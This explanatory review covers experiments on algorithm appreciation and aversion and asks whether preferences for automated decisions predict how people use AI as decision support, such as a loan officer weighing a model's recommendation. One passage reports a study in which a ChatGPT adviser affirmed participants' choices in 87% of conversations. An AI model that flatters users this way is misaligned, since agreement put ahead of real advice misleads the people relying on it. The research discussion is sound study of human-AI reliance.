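# Do findings that people prefer automated decisions apply to people who use AI as decision support?

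## What the question is and what the experiments measure

Organisations use algorithms to make decisions about people in two main ways. In a fully automated decision, the algorithm's output takes effect and no person can change it. In decision support, an AI gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have run more than a hundred experiments on how people respond to algorithms and other automated agents, and the results seem to conflict. In some experiments people prefer the algorithm's judgment to a human's (algorithm appreciation), and in others they avoid the algorithm (algorithm aversion). Whether a preference for automated decisions also holds for people who use AI as decision support is a separate question.

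An applicant asks a lender for 10,000 euros. The lender's model rejects her application based on her income, debts and payment history. The lender sends her a refusal letter, and nobody there can reverse the decision. In a second version of this case, the lender, model and applicant are the same, but the model's refusal appears on a loan officer's screen as a recommendation. The officer reads the file, compares it with the model's output, and approves or refuses the loan himself.

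Suppose a survey finds that most loan applicants would rather have a model decide than a loan officer, because they expect it to be fairer. The applicants were comparing two other parties who might make the decision, whereas an officer using the model compares its recommendation with his own reading of a file. A manager would therefore need a further assumption at each step to conclude from the survey that officers will welcome the model, that they will follow its recommendations, and that lending will improve as a result. An officer can think well of the model and still overrule it, or distrust it and follow its recommendation because he wants to finish work.

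A wrong guess about how officers will use the model hurts either the lender or the applicant. If officers follow the model less than the manager expects, the lender has paid for software that changes few loan decisions. If they follow it whatever it recommends, they add little as a human in the loop, meaning a person who can accept, change or reject an algorithm's output before it takes effect. The applicant then gets hardly any human review, even though the process formally includes it.

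The distinction between the two versions of the lender is common in research. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of 120 articles, separates advisory AI, which leaves the decision to a human, from "performative" AI, which acts by itself. It also describes an intermediate arrangement in which the AI acts unless and until a human overseer overrides it. At the lender, the refusal would go out at noon unless the officer stopped it. He would have the same formal power as before, but doing nothing would now mean accepting the model's decision.

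### Who the participant is

Much of the confusion arises because experimenters give participants different roles. A participant can be the decision subject, the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, a patient or a worker who gets orders. Decision subjects do not make the decision in either version of the lender example, so experimenters can only ask what they would accept or find fair, or watch how they behave afterwards. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments on how people deal with automated agents, cites a field experiment in Alibaba warehouses in which workers perceived the lists of goods to collect as fairer when an algorithm assigned them than when human managers did.

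Other experiments study delegation, in which the participant hands a decision to another person or to an algorithm and has to accept the result. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) had students play a business owner who assigned a service either to an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or to human experts with a 60% chance. Students earned four euros if the service succeeded, so choosing the algorithm earned them 2.80 euros on average and choosing the experts 2.40. The groups differed only in the story they were given, which ranged from weather forecasts and recipes to medical scans and criminal files. The more serious the consequences in the story, the more often participants chose the experts despite the lower chance of success. Participants could not look at the algorithm's answer and correct it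 after choosing.

The loan officer is in a third position, receiving advice and then deciding. The standard laboratory version is the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person gives an estimate, receives advice and gives a final estimate. The first estimate lets the experimenter see what the advice changed. Field evidence from lending is thin. Chugunova and Sele cite one experiment in which credit officers put in more effort when they expected input from a decision-support system than when they expected it from a colleague. More effort does not imply more reliance on the system, because an officer who works harder on a file may as easily end up further from the system's answer as closer to it.

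Finally, the participant may be an observer who reads about and judges somebody else's decision. In one study, which Chugunova and Sele also describe, observers gave a physician less credit for correct decisions and less blame for wrong ones if the physician had used an automated aid. Observers' opinions may well matter to a loan officer who has to justify his decisions to colleagues, but they are not evidence of what he will do with a recommendation.

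*The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021) reviews workplace studies of decision subjects ("second parties") and observers ("third parties"). It concludes that people react differently to automated decisions when humans keep some control. It also warns that the findings may not generalise well because the studies rely heavily on vignettes, short written scenarios to which participants respond. Both points are reasons not to apply the applicants' survey results directly to the officer.

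### Choosing, rating and moving towards advice

The simplest measure is the share of participants who choose the algorithm. How to interpret that share depends on the alternative offered, which may be another lay person, an expert or the participant's own judgment. Ratings are even weaker evidence, because participants only mark on a scale how fair, acceptable or trustworthy an algorithm is, and their answers have no consequences.

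Reliance is something else: how far a person's final decision follows the advice received, whatever the person says about its source. For numerical estimates the usual measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the loan officer has to value a machine that an applicant offers as security. His first estimate is €60,000, the model's is €80,000, and he settles on €70,000. He has moved €10,000 out of a possible €20,000, so his weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the model's estimate, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it. The weight is negative if he moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if he overshoots it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the paper whose experiments gave the phenomenon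 its name, resets negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because there is no distance to move.

Logg and colleagues explain that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person and wants to be accurate should generally average the advice with their own estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. People usually move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. A low weight on an algorithm's advice is therefore weak evidence that people dislike algorithms unless the experimenter has shown that the same people would have given a human's advice more weight.

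Most people can choose an algorithm over a human adviser even when those who choose the human give the advice more weight. In a second invented example, 100 people each start with an estimate of 60, choose a source of advice, and receive a recommendation of 80. The 66 who choose the algorithm move 30% of the way to its advice and finish at 66, while the 34 who choose a human move 50% of the way and finish at 70. It would be accurate to report that two thirds preferred the algorithm, but the human's advice moved the people who chose it further, by 10 points compared with 6.

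These made-up figures would not prove that human advice is more persuasive, because people chose their own group. Those who ask for a human may take advice readily from anyone. To find out, an experimenter would have to assign the sources at random. But the example does show that preferring an adviser does not determine how much someone relies on it. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stuck with an intuitive judgment while admitting that another was more likely to be correct, and infer that people may endorse an adviser and still not act on the advice. Baines and colleagues treat seeking advice and using it as separate steps with separate causes.

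### Switching, and switching when it is right to

Loan officers mostly either approve or refuse an application. For such yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people change their answer to match the advice. The resulting rate depends heavily on which cases they divide that count by. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only cases where the user's first decision differs from the AI's, and computes the share in which the user switches. Other studies report how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, which includes all the cases where they would have given the same answer anyway.

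If a loan officer's first decision matches the model's on 70 of 100 files, and he then switches to the model's decision on 19 of the other 30, his switch rate is 19/30, or 63%. Counted over all the files, it is 19%, and his final agreement with the model is 89%. These three measures are not interchangeable when comparing experiments.

None of these measures, including weight on advice, shows whether the officer was wise to change his answer. He moved his estimate of the machine's price from 60 to 70. If the machine later sells for 78, the move cut his error from 18 to 8, but if it sells for 58, the move raised his error from 2 to 12. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, and experimenters need cases with known answers to measure it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls measuring appropriate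 reliance a more complex challenge than recording how far people follow advice, since a person can be good at following right advice and bad at rejecting wrong advice, or the reverse.

The usual solution is to report two rates. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) computes both from cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice. The first rate is how often the person switches when the advice is right, and the second is how often the person keeps their answer when the advice is wrong. The example below uses two invented officers who each disagree with the model on 30 files. The model is right on 20 of these files and wrong on 10.

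| | Officer A | Officer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches where the model is right (20 files) | 14 | 19 |
| Switches where the model is wrong (10 files) | 5 | 0 |
| Switch rate | 63% | 63% |
| Follows correct advice | 70% | 95% |
| Holds firm against wrong advice | 50% | 100% |

The two officers have the same switch rate, but Officer A ends up right on 19 of the disputed files and Officer B on 29. Officer A's five bad switches are over-reliance. Any made when other information in the file showed that the model was wrong are also automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation despite such evidence.

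Real participants can resemble Officer A. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested how people detect lies with AI advisers of low, medium and high quality. Participants switched to the AI's guess in about 21% of the cases where their own guess differed. Those who had no information about the adviser's quality switched at rates of 22, 24 and 25%. These differences could have been due to chance, so they relied on the worst adviser about as much as on the best. Participants who were told the quality switched more often for the best adviser than for the other two.

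Researchers have not settled on one way of scoring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found that ten used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final decision. Under that scheme, a loan officer who would have approved a bad loan anyway counts as over-reliant if the model also recommends approval, even though the advice changed nothing. Another ten studies used the pair of rates from the table, which leave such cases out. Raees and Papangelis also argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely appropriately, because someone can rate a system highly simply for agreeing with them. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, so even the best measures have seldom been used on people like loan officers.

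### What counts as appreciation or aversion

Algorithm appreciation means choosing an algorithm's judgment more often than an equivalent human judgment, or giving it more weight. Algorithm aversion means choosing an algorithm's judgment less often than an equivalent or worse human judgment, or giving it less weight. Because each definition covers both choice and weight, the 100 people in the invented example show appreciation in what they choose and what looks like aversion in how much weight they give the algorithm's judgment. Anyone who reports appreciation or aversion therefore has to specify whether they observed it in choice or in weight.

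Published usage is looser. Filiz and colleagues collected 24 definitions of algorithm aversion and found that some cover only the rejection of an algorithm that is recognisably the better option, while others include any basic disapproval of algorithms. Filiz and colleagues take the strict view that people must know they are giving up expected gains. Several of the definitions also require that people have seen the algorithm make a mistake or learned that it is imperfect. Another, from a 2019 accounting paper by Commerford and colleagues, requires only that people discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a human.

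These definitions can classify the same officer differently. Suppose an officer gives a weight of 0.3 to a colleague's valuation and 0.2 to an identical one from the model, with no reason to think either source better. He is averse to algorithms under the definition of Commerford and colleagues but not under that of Filiz and colleagues. A second officer knows that the model values machines more accurately than he does but still prices every machine himself, and would do the same if a better-qualified colleague offered to price them. Under the strict definition he is averse to algorithms, though he may just have a high opinion of his own judgment.

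The term "appreciation" has the same problem. Mahmud, Islam and colleagues define it in *Decoding algorithm appreciation* as reliance, or a tendency to rely, on algorithms in decision-making. This definition doesn't compare algorithms with humans, and it treats preference and reliance as the same thing.

Loose terms have already led researchers to overgeneralize one finding. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced "algorithm aversion" in 2015 to describe how people became less likely to choose an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues show that later papers cite the work as proof that people trust humans more than computers in general. Yet in the 2015 study's control conditions, participants who had not watched the algorithm perform chose it more often than they chose themselves or another person.

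### The hypothesis about decision authority

Chugunova and Sele try to reconcile the findings of appreciation and aversion by sorting experiments according to who holds the authority to decide: the human and the automated agent jointly, the automated agent alone or nearly so, or the human with the agent in support. The results then look less contradictory. Most of the aversion studies they review made participants choose between a human and an automated decision-maker, while the appreciation studies mostly gave participants advice and left the decision to them. Chugunova and Sele hypothesize that people readily accept algorithmic support, sometimes too readily, but resist giving up the decision altogether. The journal version of *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022), which by then covered 138 studies, kept this conclusion.

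On this account, the same person can be appreciative in one situation and averse in another without changing their opinion of algorithms. For example, a loan officer might gladly take a model's valuation while he sets the final figure, but object when the lender proposes to let the model set it. One vignette in the review fits this account well. Participants could leave a moral decision in medicine to a doctor, an autonomous computer system, or a doctor advised by the system, and they most often chose the advised doctor.

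That vignette also shows an ambiguity in the hypothesis, which could mean that people want to keep authority themselves or that they want some human to have it. The participants who picked the advised doctor wanted a human to decide, but had no authority of their own to keep. Chugunova and Sele allow for both readings when they write of retaining "at least some form of human determination", and they add that merely feeling in charge may be enough. The two readings coincide for a loan officer but differ for the applicant, who never had authority over the decision.

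Chugunova and Sele note that the hypothesis rests on relatively few studies and needs targeted research. Their review also includes results that don't fit it well. In one experiment, participants who made the final decision themselves gave more weight to investment advice from a human than to a statistical forecast, and managers at a clothing retailer tended to reject a support system's advice on markdowns. Besides authority, the studies they compare differ in whether participants saw the algorithm make mistakes and in whether the alternative to it was the participant's own judgment or a stranger's. Either difference could produce aversion in one study and appreciation in another, even if authority had no effect.

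A fairer test holds the task and the algorithm constant and varies only the right to override. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) did this in a market game with 100 participants in each condition. Participants adopted a pricing algorithm 53% of the time when adoption bound them to its prices, and 29 percentage points more often when they could override it. This supports the hypothesis for adoption. But participants who could override the algorithm did so repeatedly, so the higher adoption rate is little evidence of how closely they followed it. Participants also chose between the algorithm and their own pricing, not another person's, so the experiment did not test appreciation in the strict sense.

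If Chugunova and Sele are right, a preference for an algorithm that has the final say is harder to obtain than a preference for one that only advises, and people who show the first should be at least as willing to accept the same algorithm as support. The hypothesis doesn't cover how much weight they would then give its advice, or whether they would notice its errors. Seven cases, each an experiment or a group of experiments, test these claims. The hypothesis would be doubtful if people who keep the decision regularly gave an algorithm's advice less weight than an equivalent human's, or if people were just as likely to choose an algorithm when they couldn't adjust its answer.

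## The experiments that named algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues coined the term "algorithm appreciation" for a finding about advice, not automated decisions. Most of their experiments used the judge-advisor design, so participants kept the final say. The evidence therefore applies more directly to a loan officer who reads a model's recommendation than to an applicant whom a model refuses outright. Only one experiment in the paper asked participants to give up control of the result, and it used a different measure from most of the others.

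### The same number under two labels

An algorithm and a human adviser usually give different advice, so if people follow the algorithm more closely, its advice may have been better. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by using the average of many people's guesses as the advice. They could truthfully describe an average either as the view of the people who guessed or as the output of a very simple algorithm. All participants in an experiment then received the same advice, and only its description varied.

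In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was 163, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. One group read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from past participants' estimates, and the other read that it was the average of those estimates. Although the two descriptions mean almost the same thing, on average the first group moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, and the second group moved 30%. Participants who were more comfortable with numbers relied more on the algorithm's advice, but age made no difference.

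The next two tasks depended more on taste. In one, participants saw the earlier positions of ten songs on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart, and predicted where each would rank. In the other, they read a description of a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the person described would find the date and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. The advice was the average forecast of 275 earlier participants for the songs and of 48 for the dates.

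| Task | Participants | Weight on advice, human label | Weight on advice, algorithm label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The gap is between 0.12 and 0.16 in all three tasks. It is only slightly smaller for romantic attraction, where one might expect people to trust other people more.

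Researchers in the field expected that. Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict how much weight participants would give to human and algorithmic advice. More accurate predictions improved their chances of winning $100. On average, the academics predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice. In fact, participants gave algorithmic advice more weight, by a margin nearly as large. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

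### Choosing an adviser

Participants in these experiments saw only one source of advice, whereas many earlier studies that found aversion had asked people to choose between two. Logg and colleagues therefore repeated the photograph task with 154 people in three groups. One group received advice from an algorithm and gave it a weight of 0.50, while another received advice from another participant and gave it a weight of 0.35. The third group chose their adviser, and 39 of the 52 people in it (75%) chose the algorithm.

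The 75% who chose the algorithm were choosing an adviser, because everyone in the group still gave their own final estimate. They then gave its advice a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.41 among those who chose the person. Only 13 people chose the person, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But these results show no sign of the pattern in the earlier invented example, in which most people chose the algorithm and then followed it less closely than the others followed their human adviser.

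### Choosing whose estimate counts

Only the third experiment resembles an automated decision. Its 403 participants had to rank an American state from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers who had departed from it in 2011. They first read what information they would get about the state, such as its number of major airports and its median household income. They also read about a statistical model that experienced transportation analysts had developed. The model had only information that participants would also receive. The instructions called it "sophisticated", which is much more flattering than the word "algorithm" alone, as used in the earlier experiments.

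Participants then chose whose estimate alone would determine their bonus, which ranged from 10 cents for an answer within six ranks of the truth to a dollar for a correct one. One group chose between the model and another participant, and the other group chose between the model and themselves. They chose before seeing the information about the state or making any estimate. A loan officer would be in the same position if he had to choose, before opening a file, whether he or the model would decide it, and could not change his mind afterward.

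In the first group 88% chose the model over another participant. In the second, 66% chose it over themselves.

It is tempting to set these percentages beside the weights of 0.37 to 0.50 and conclude that people like algorithms much better as decision-makers than as advisers. The two kinds of number cannot be compared in this way. A share counts how many people put one source ahead of another, even if only by a little, while a weight on advice measures how far they move. Suppose a participant's own estimates have a typical error of 10 ranks, the model's 9 and another participant's 11. Anyone who knew this and wanted the bonus would choose the model every time, so the share choosing it would be 100% against either rival. In an advice experiment the same person should combine the estimates. If the errors are independent and do not lean in one direction, the most accurate weight is

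weight on advice = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

This gives a weight of 0.55 (100/181) for the model and 0.45 (100/221) for the other participant. The same beliefs can therefore produce both a unanimous choice and a difference in weight of only 0.10.

The example also shows that participants gave up accuracy by delegating. Relying on the model alone leaves a typical error of 9 ranks, but averaging it with one's own estimate, with a weight of 0.55 on the model, reduces the error to 6.7. The real gain would be smaller, since both estimates were based on the same information and would often have been wrong together. Still, choosing the model in this experiment does not show that a person would be good at using it as support.

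Logg and colleagues explain the drop from 88% to 66% by people's high opinion of their own judgment. Participants who could choose their own estimate were more confident in it than the other group was in a stranger's, and both groups were about equally confident in the model. This explanation is plausible, but only the participants who could choose their own estimate could keep control of their bonus. A wish to keep control of the decision, which Chugunova and Sele would predict, could therefore account for some or all of the drop.

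Even so, two thirds of the second group gave the decision away, which is some evidence against the idea that people generally resist doing so. No group could see the model's estimate and adjust it, so the experiment cannot show whether still more people would have accepted the model with that option. The 66% figure is also not stable. Logg and colleagues took their materials from the 2015 study of algorithm aversion, and they note that participants in that study had no clear preference when they received the same materials and no record of past performance.

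### Seventy national security professionals

The fourth experiment returned to advice and compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year
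- Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017

The advice on these events was an average of forecasts from a public forecasting tournament, again under a human or an algorithmic label.

Lay participants showed the usual preference for the algorithm's advice. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both sources, so the low weight they gave the algorithm's advice is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

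Ignoring the advice seems to have made the professionals less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well after human advice, but the lay participants did better after algorithmic advice. This comparison rests on just three events, and the advice was poor for one of them, giving a 12% chance of cyber sanctions that were imposed on 29 December 2016. The two groups also differed in much more than expertise; for example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men. The result is a reason not to assume that a loan officer would weigh advice as lay people do, but it doesn't establish how professionals in general behave. Later experiments with people who are accountable for their decisions provide more direct evidence on that.

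### What the short descriptions leave open

Participants in the advice experiments knew almost nothing about the algorithm. For the songs and the dates, they learned little more than that an algorithm had made the estimate. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, most gave sensible answers, usually about calculations or step-by-step procedures. So participants probably understood the word, but they had to guess how good this particular algorithm was. The experiments also gave them no feedback on its accuracy, and in the 2015 study, seeing an algorithm make mistakes produced aversion. By contrast, a loan officer who has used a model for a year has seen some of its approvals default.

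The stakes were low as well. Participants typically competed for a $10 raffle prize, and nobody else suffered if they were wrong. The advice was an average of human guesses, so it had none of the strange errors that a machine-learning model can make and a person would not. This helped isolate the effect of the label, but it means the experiments tested how people respond to the word "algorithm" more than how they respond to any algorithm a lender would buy.

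The human advisers were mostly ordinary participants, too. Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm, and that this preference could be stronger than algorithm appreciation. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people, gives some reason to take this seriously. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The 11-point difference between neutral and high quality is close to the gap that the word "algorithm" produced. Perhaps participants took the word as a sign of quality, in which case describing a human adviser as a "certified valuer" might have had just as large an effect.

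### Appreciation is not over-reliance

These results don't show that people trusted algorithms too much. Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, while over-reliance means giving advice more weight than it deserves. For example, a loan officer who gives a colleague's valuation a weight of 0.1 and a model's 0.3 appreciates the algorithm, but relies on it too little if its valuation deserves 0.9. An officer who gives both valuations a weight of 0.8 when both deserve 0.4 relies on them too much without preferring either.

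Logg and colleagues tested the difference in a further experiment with 671 people, who again made a visual estimate. One group received advice from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and the other from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. The best weight for one random person's advice is again about 0.5. For the average of 314 people it is close to 1, because a participant's own guess adds almost nothing to so many others.

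Participants again showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. But these weights fell short of the best ones by 0.66 for the algorithm and only 0.26 for the person, so by this standard participants underused the algorithm's advice more, even though they preferred it. The benchmark is somewhat harsh, because the description mentioned the 314 participants without explaining that the algorithm averaged their estimates. A cautious person might therefore have kept some weight on their own guess, though it would take a great deal of caution to justify a weight as low as 0.34.

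People can also value an algorithm's advice too highly. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants advice on stock prices from an algorithm, financial analysts or students. Participants offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, although these were no better than the others, and used them as heavily as the analysts'. Participants still overpaid in a second experiment that gave them detailed feedback. A preference for algorithms therefore doesn't show whether people rely on them too little or too much, which depends on how good the algorithms are.

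### Later tests of the label

Psychologists have mostly reproduced the basic result. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a 2025 conference abstract, Schultze reports that most judge-advisor studies find either appreciation or no difference between algorithmic and human advice, and that the few that find aversion have methodological problems. He then ran a preregistered study designed to make aversion as likely as possible, and found appreciation. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a 2026 abstract, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tested whether combining advice from a human and an algorithm would reduce aversion, but found no aversion in two preregistered studies. Schultze is an author of both abstracts, so they are not independent confirmations. They suggest that people who keep the decision do not regularly give an algorithm less weight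 than a person. Evidence that they did would have counted against Chugunova and Sele.

Algorithm appreciation in judge-advisor experiments does not guarantee that people will appreciate algorithmic advice in other settings. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, though they agreed with both about equally often. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of a meta-analysis of consumers' responses to AI advice, reports a strong "human superiority effect".

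Experiments with language models as advisers seldom repeat the original design exactly. The closest is *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), in which 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects and then received advice from a GPT model. Some students believed the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others from a human "expert". Neither the label nor whether the advice was correct made a significant difference to how much weight students gave it. This does not contradict the earlier experiments, because Zhang's human adviser was described as an expert rather than an ordinary participant. If both labels suggest a good adviser, the difference between them should be small or absent, and a small difference would be hard to detect with 118 students.

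In Fu and Hanaki's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, first circulated in 2024 and revised in February 2026, students estimated how much of a news article was written by a person and how much by an older language model. They gave more weight to advice from GPT-4 or from linguists than to advice from fellow students, but the comparison between GPT-4 and linguists differed between two rounds of the experiment. The advisers gave their own, different answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the adviser's label. Still, the order of preference resembles the one in the older work, in that people rank an algorithm above someone like themselves, while its standing against an expert is unsettled.

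The most recent experiment let people talk to their adviser. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated the AI far higher than the human advisers for rationality and trustworthiness, and found its advice more convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could have been due to chance.

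The advisers gave people little reason to change their minds, which may explain why strong appreciation had no apparent effect on behaviour. When they suggested an amount, the AI and human advisers both averaged about £36. The AI also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A donor who is told that her planned £20 is a fine choice has no reason to change it, however much she admires the adviser.

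## Keeping the power to change the algorithm's answer

In Logg and colleagues' airline experiment, two thirds of one group let a statistical model's estimate replace their own, but they had never seen the model make a mistake. The task came from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which some participants saw the model's mistakes and became less willing to bet on it. The same three researchers later found that many more people accept an imperfect model if they can change its answers, even very slightly. If that holds generally, experiments in which people must use an algorithm's answers unchanged or not at all will underestimate how many would use it as decision support.

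### After seeing the model err

In the first of the five 2015 experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. They read data on past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each applicant's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

One group of participants first forecast results for 15 students and saw the true result each time, another watched the model do so, and a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose to have their pay for ten more students depend only on the model's forecasts or only on their own, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The choice covered all ten students, so nobody could accept the model's forecast for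 one and overrule it for another.

The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same drop in the airline task, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even among these people, the drop appeared in three of the four experiments that could test for it, and in the fourth the drop could have been due to chance.

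People were more forgiving of human mistakes. Seeing the human's forecasts, which were worse than the model's, did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human. This may be partly because they expected so much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, people who had not seen the model's forecasts thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it ranked only 6 exactly right. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15 or 16, which was more accurate, but seeing them also led people to make worse choices.

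Dietvorst and colleagues later wrote that most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance had chosen to use it. People were averse to the model when they had seen it err and had to either accept its answers unchanged or not use them at all.

A wish to keep control cannot be the full explanation. In one of the experiments, participants gave up control whether they chose the model's forecasts or another person's, and those who had seen the model err chose it less often than those who had not. People's confidence in their own judgment also matters. When Dietvorst and colleagues set an easier target, paying for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, participants were more confident in themselves and no less confident in the model, but fewer chose the model.

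### A change of two percentiles

An admissions officer who has seen a model make mistakes might well want to use it but change the answers that look wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave people that option in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018). Participants used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict the students' percentiles on a standardised mathematics test. They did not see any of the model's forecasts beforehand, but they read that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

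The first experiment put 288 people in four conditions:

- **No changes:** they chose between the model's forecasts as they stood and their own.
- **Small changes:** if they chose the model, they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.
- **Some forecasts:** if they chose the model, they could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students by any amount.
- **Free use:** they saw every forecast by the model and used it as they liked, without having to choose.

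Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could make small changes and to 73% when they could overrule half the forecasts. The free-use group made no choice, so it has no comparable share.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of participants when they could not change its forecasts, 71% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. The differences among the last three figures could easily be due to chance.

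The model's forecasts are typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so changing one by two percentiles can improve it very little. If the model places a student at the 60th percentile and the true figure is the 42nd, the largest permitted correction reduces the error from 18 to 16. People are therefore unlikely to have wanted the option mainly to improve accuracy. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by only 5.0 percentiles on average when allowed 10, by 2.6 when allowed 5, and by 1.3 when allowed 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, and care much less about how much.

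A simpler reason to expect some increase is that people who are content with an adjustable model's forecasts can also leave them alone. The option to adjust should therefore put nobody off, and it may win over people who were nearly indifferent. It is still surprising that such a small option persuaded a fifth of the participants. Nobody tested a limit below 2 percentiles, so a purely symbolic power, such as a button to confirm the model's answer, may not have the same effect.

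The same increase appeared in a different task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Participants could choose to use a model that was off by 80 bikes on average. When they could not change its predictions, 51% chose the model, compared with 74% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Charts showing how the model worked did not significantly change how many people chose it (64% with the charts and 60% without).

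### Control also helps a human forecaster

These experiments show that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its answers, but they don't show whether people prefer it to another person. Dietvorst and colleagues compared the two in a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people. One group could use their own forecasts or an algorithm's, and the other could use their own or those of a past participant with no special expertise. Both groups were told that the forecasts they were offered were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

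| Source of the forecasts | Share choosing it, no changes | Share choosing it, changes up to 5 percentiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 46% | 69% |
| Past participant | 21% | 41% |

Being allowed to adjust the forecasts raised uptake by 23 points for the algorithm and 20 for the person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The algorithm's lead over the person was 25 points when forecasts were binding and 28 when they were adjustable. The preference found in binding choices therefore carried over to decision support almost unchanged here, and this is some of the most direct evidence on that question. However, the person was an ordinary participant, so the result doesn't show how a human expert would have fared.

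### What the freedom to change cost

In the first two experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than people who could only use the model unchanged or reject it, because more of them chose to use it. To isolate the effect of the adjustments, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for ten forecasts, so that nobody could refuse the model. Some had to accept its forecasts, some could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely.

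Participants who had to accept the model's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those who could change them freely, but they were the least satisfied with their method. Participants who could make only small changes were about as satisfied as those who could change the forecasts freely. Their accuracy fell between that of the other two groups but did not differ significantly from either.

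After learning how large their errors had been, all participants chose a method for a second round. They could use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model with changes, which were limited for some participants and unlimited for others. More than 80% in every group used the model in some form. Of those who had changed its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change them. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that the participants who had been unable to change the model's forecasts had made none of their own, and so had received no negative feedback about their own ability.

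In that round, people offered limited changes were again more accurate than those offered free changes. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that larger changes may improve accuracy when the person knows something important that the model does not. Their participants had no such knowledge, but a loan officer may have visited the applicant's workshop, so this result may not be a good reason for a manager to let staff change a model's answer only slightly. In the bicycle experiment, where participants also knew nothing extra, Bohlen and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between limited and free changes. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions.

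### More users, but not always closer to the model

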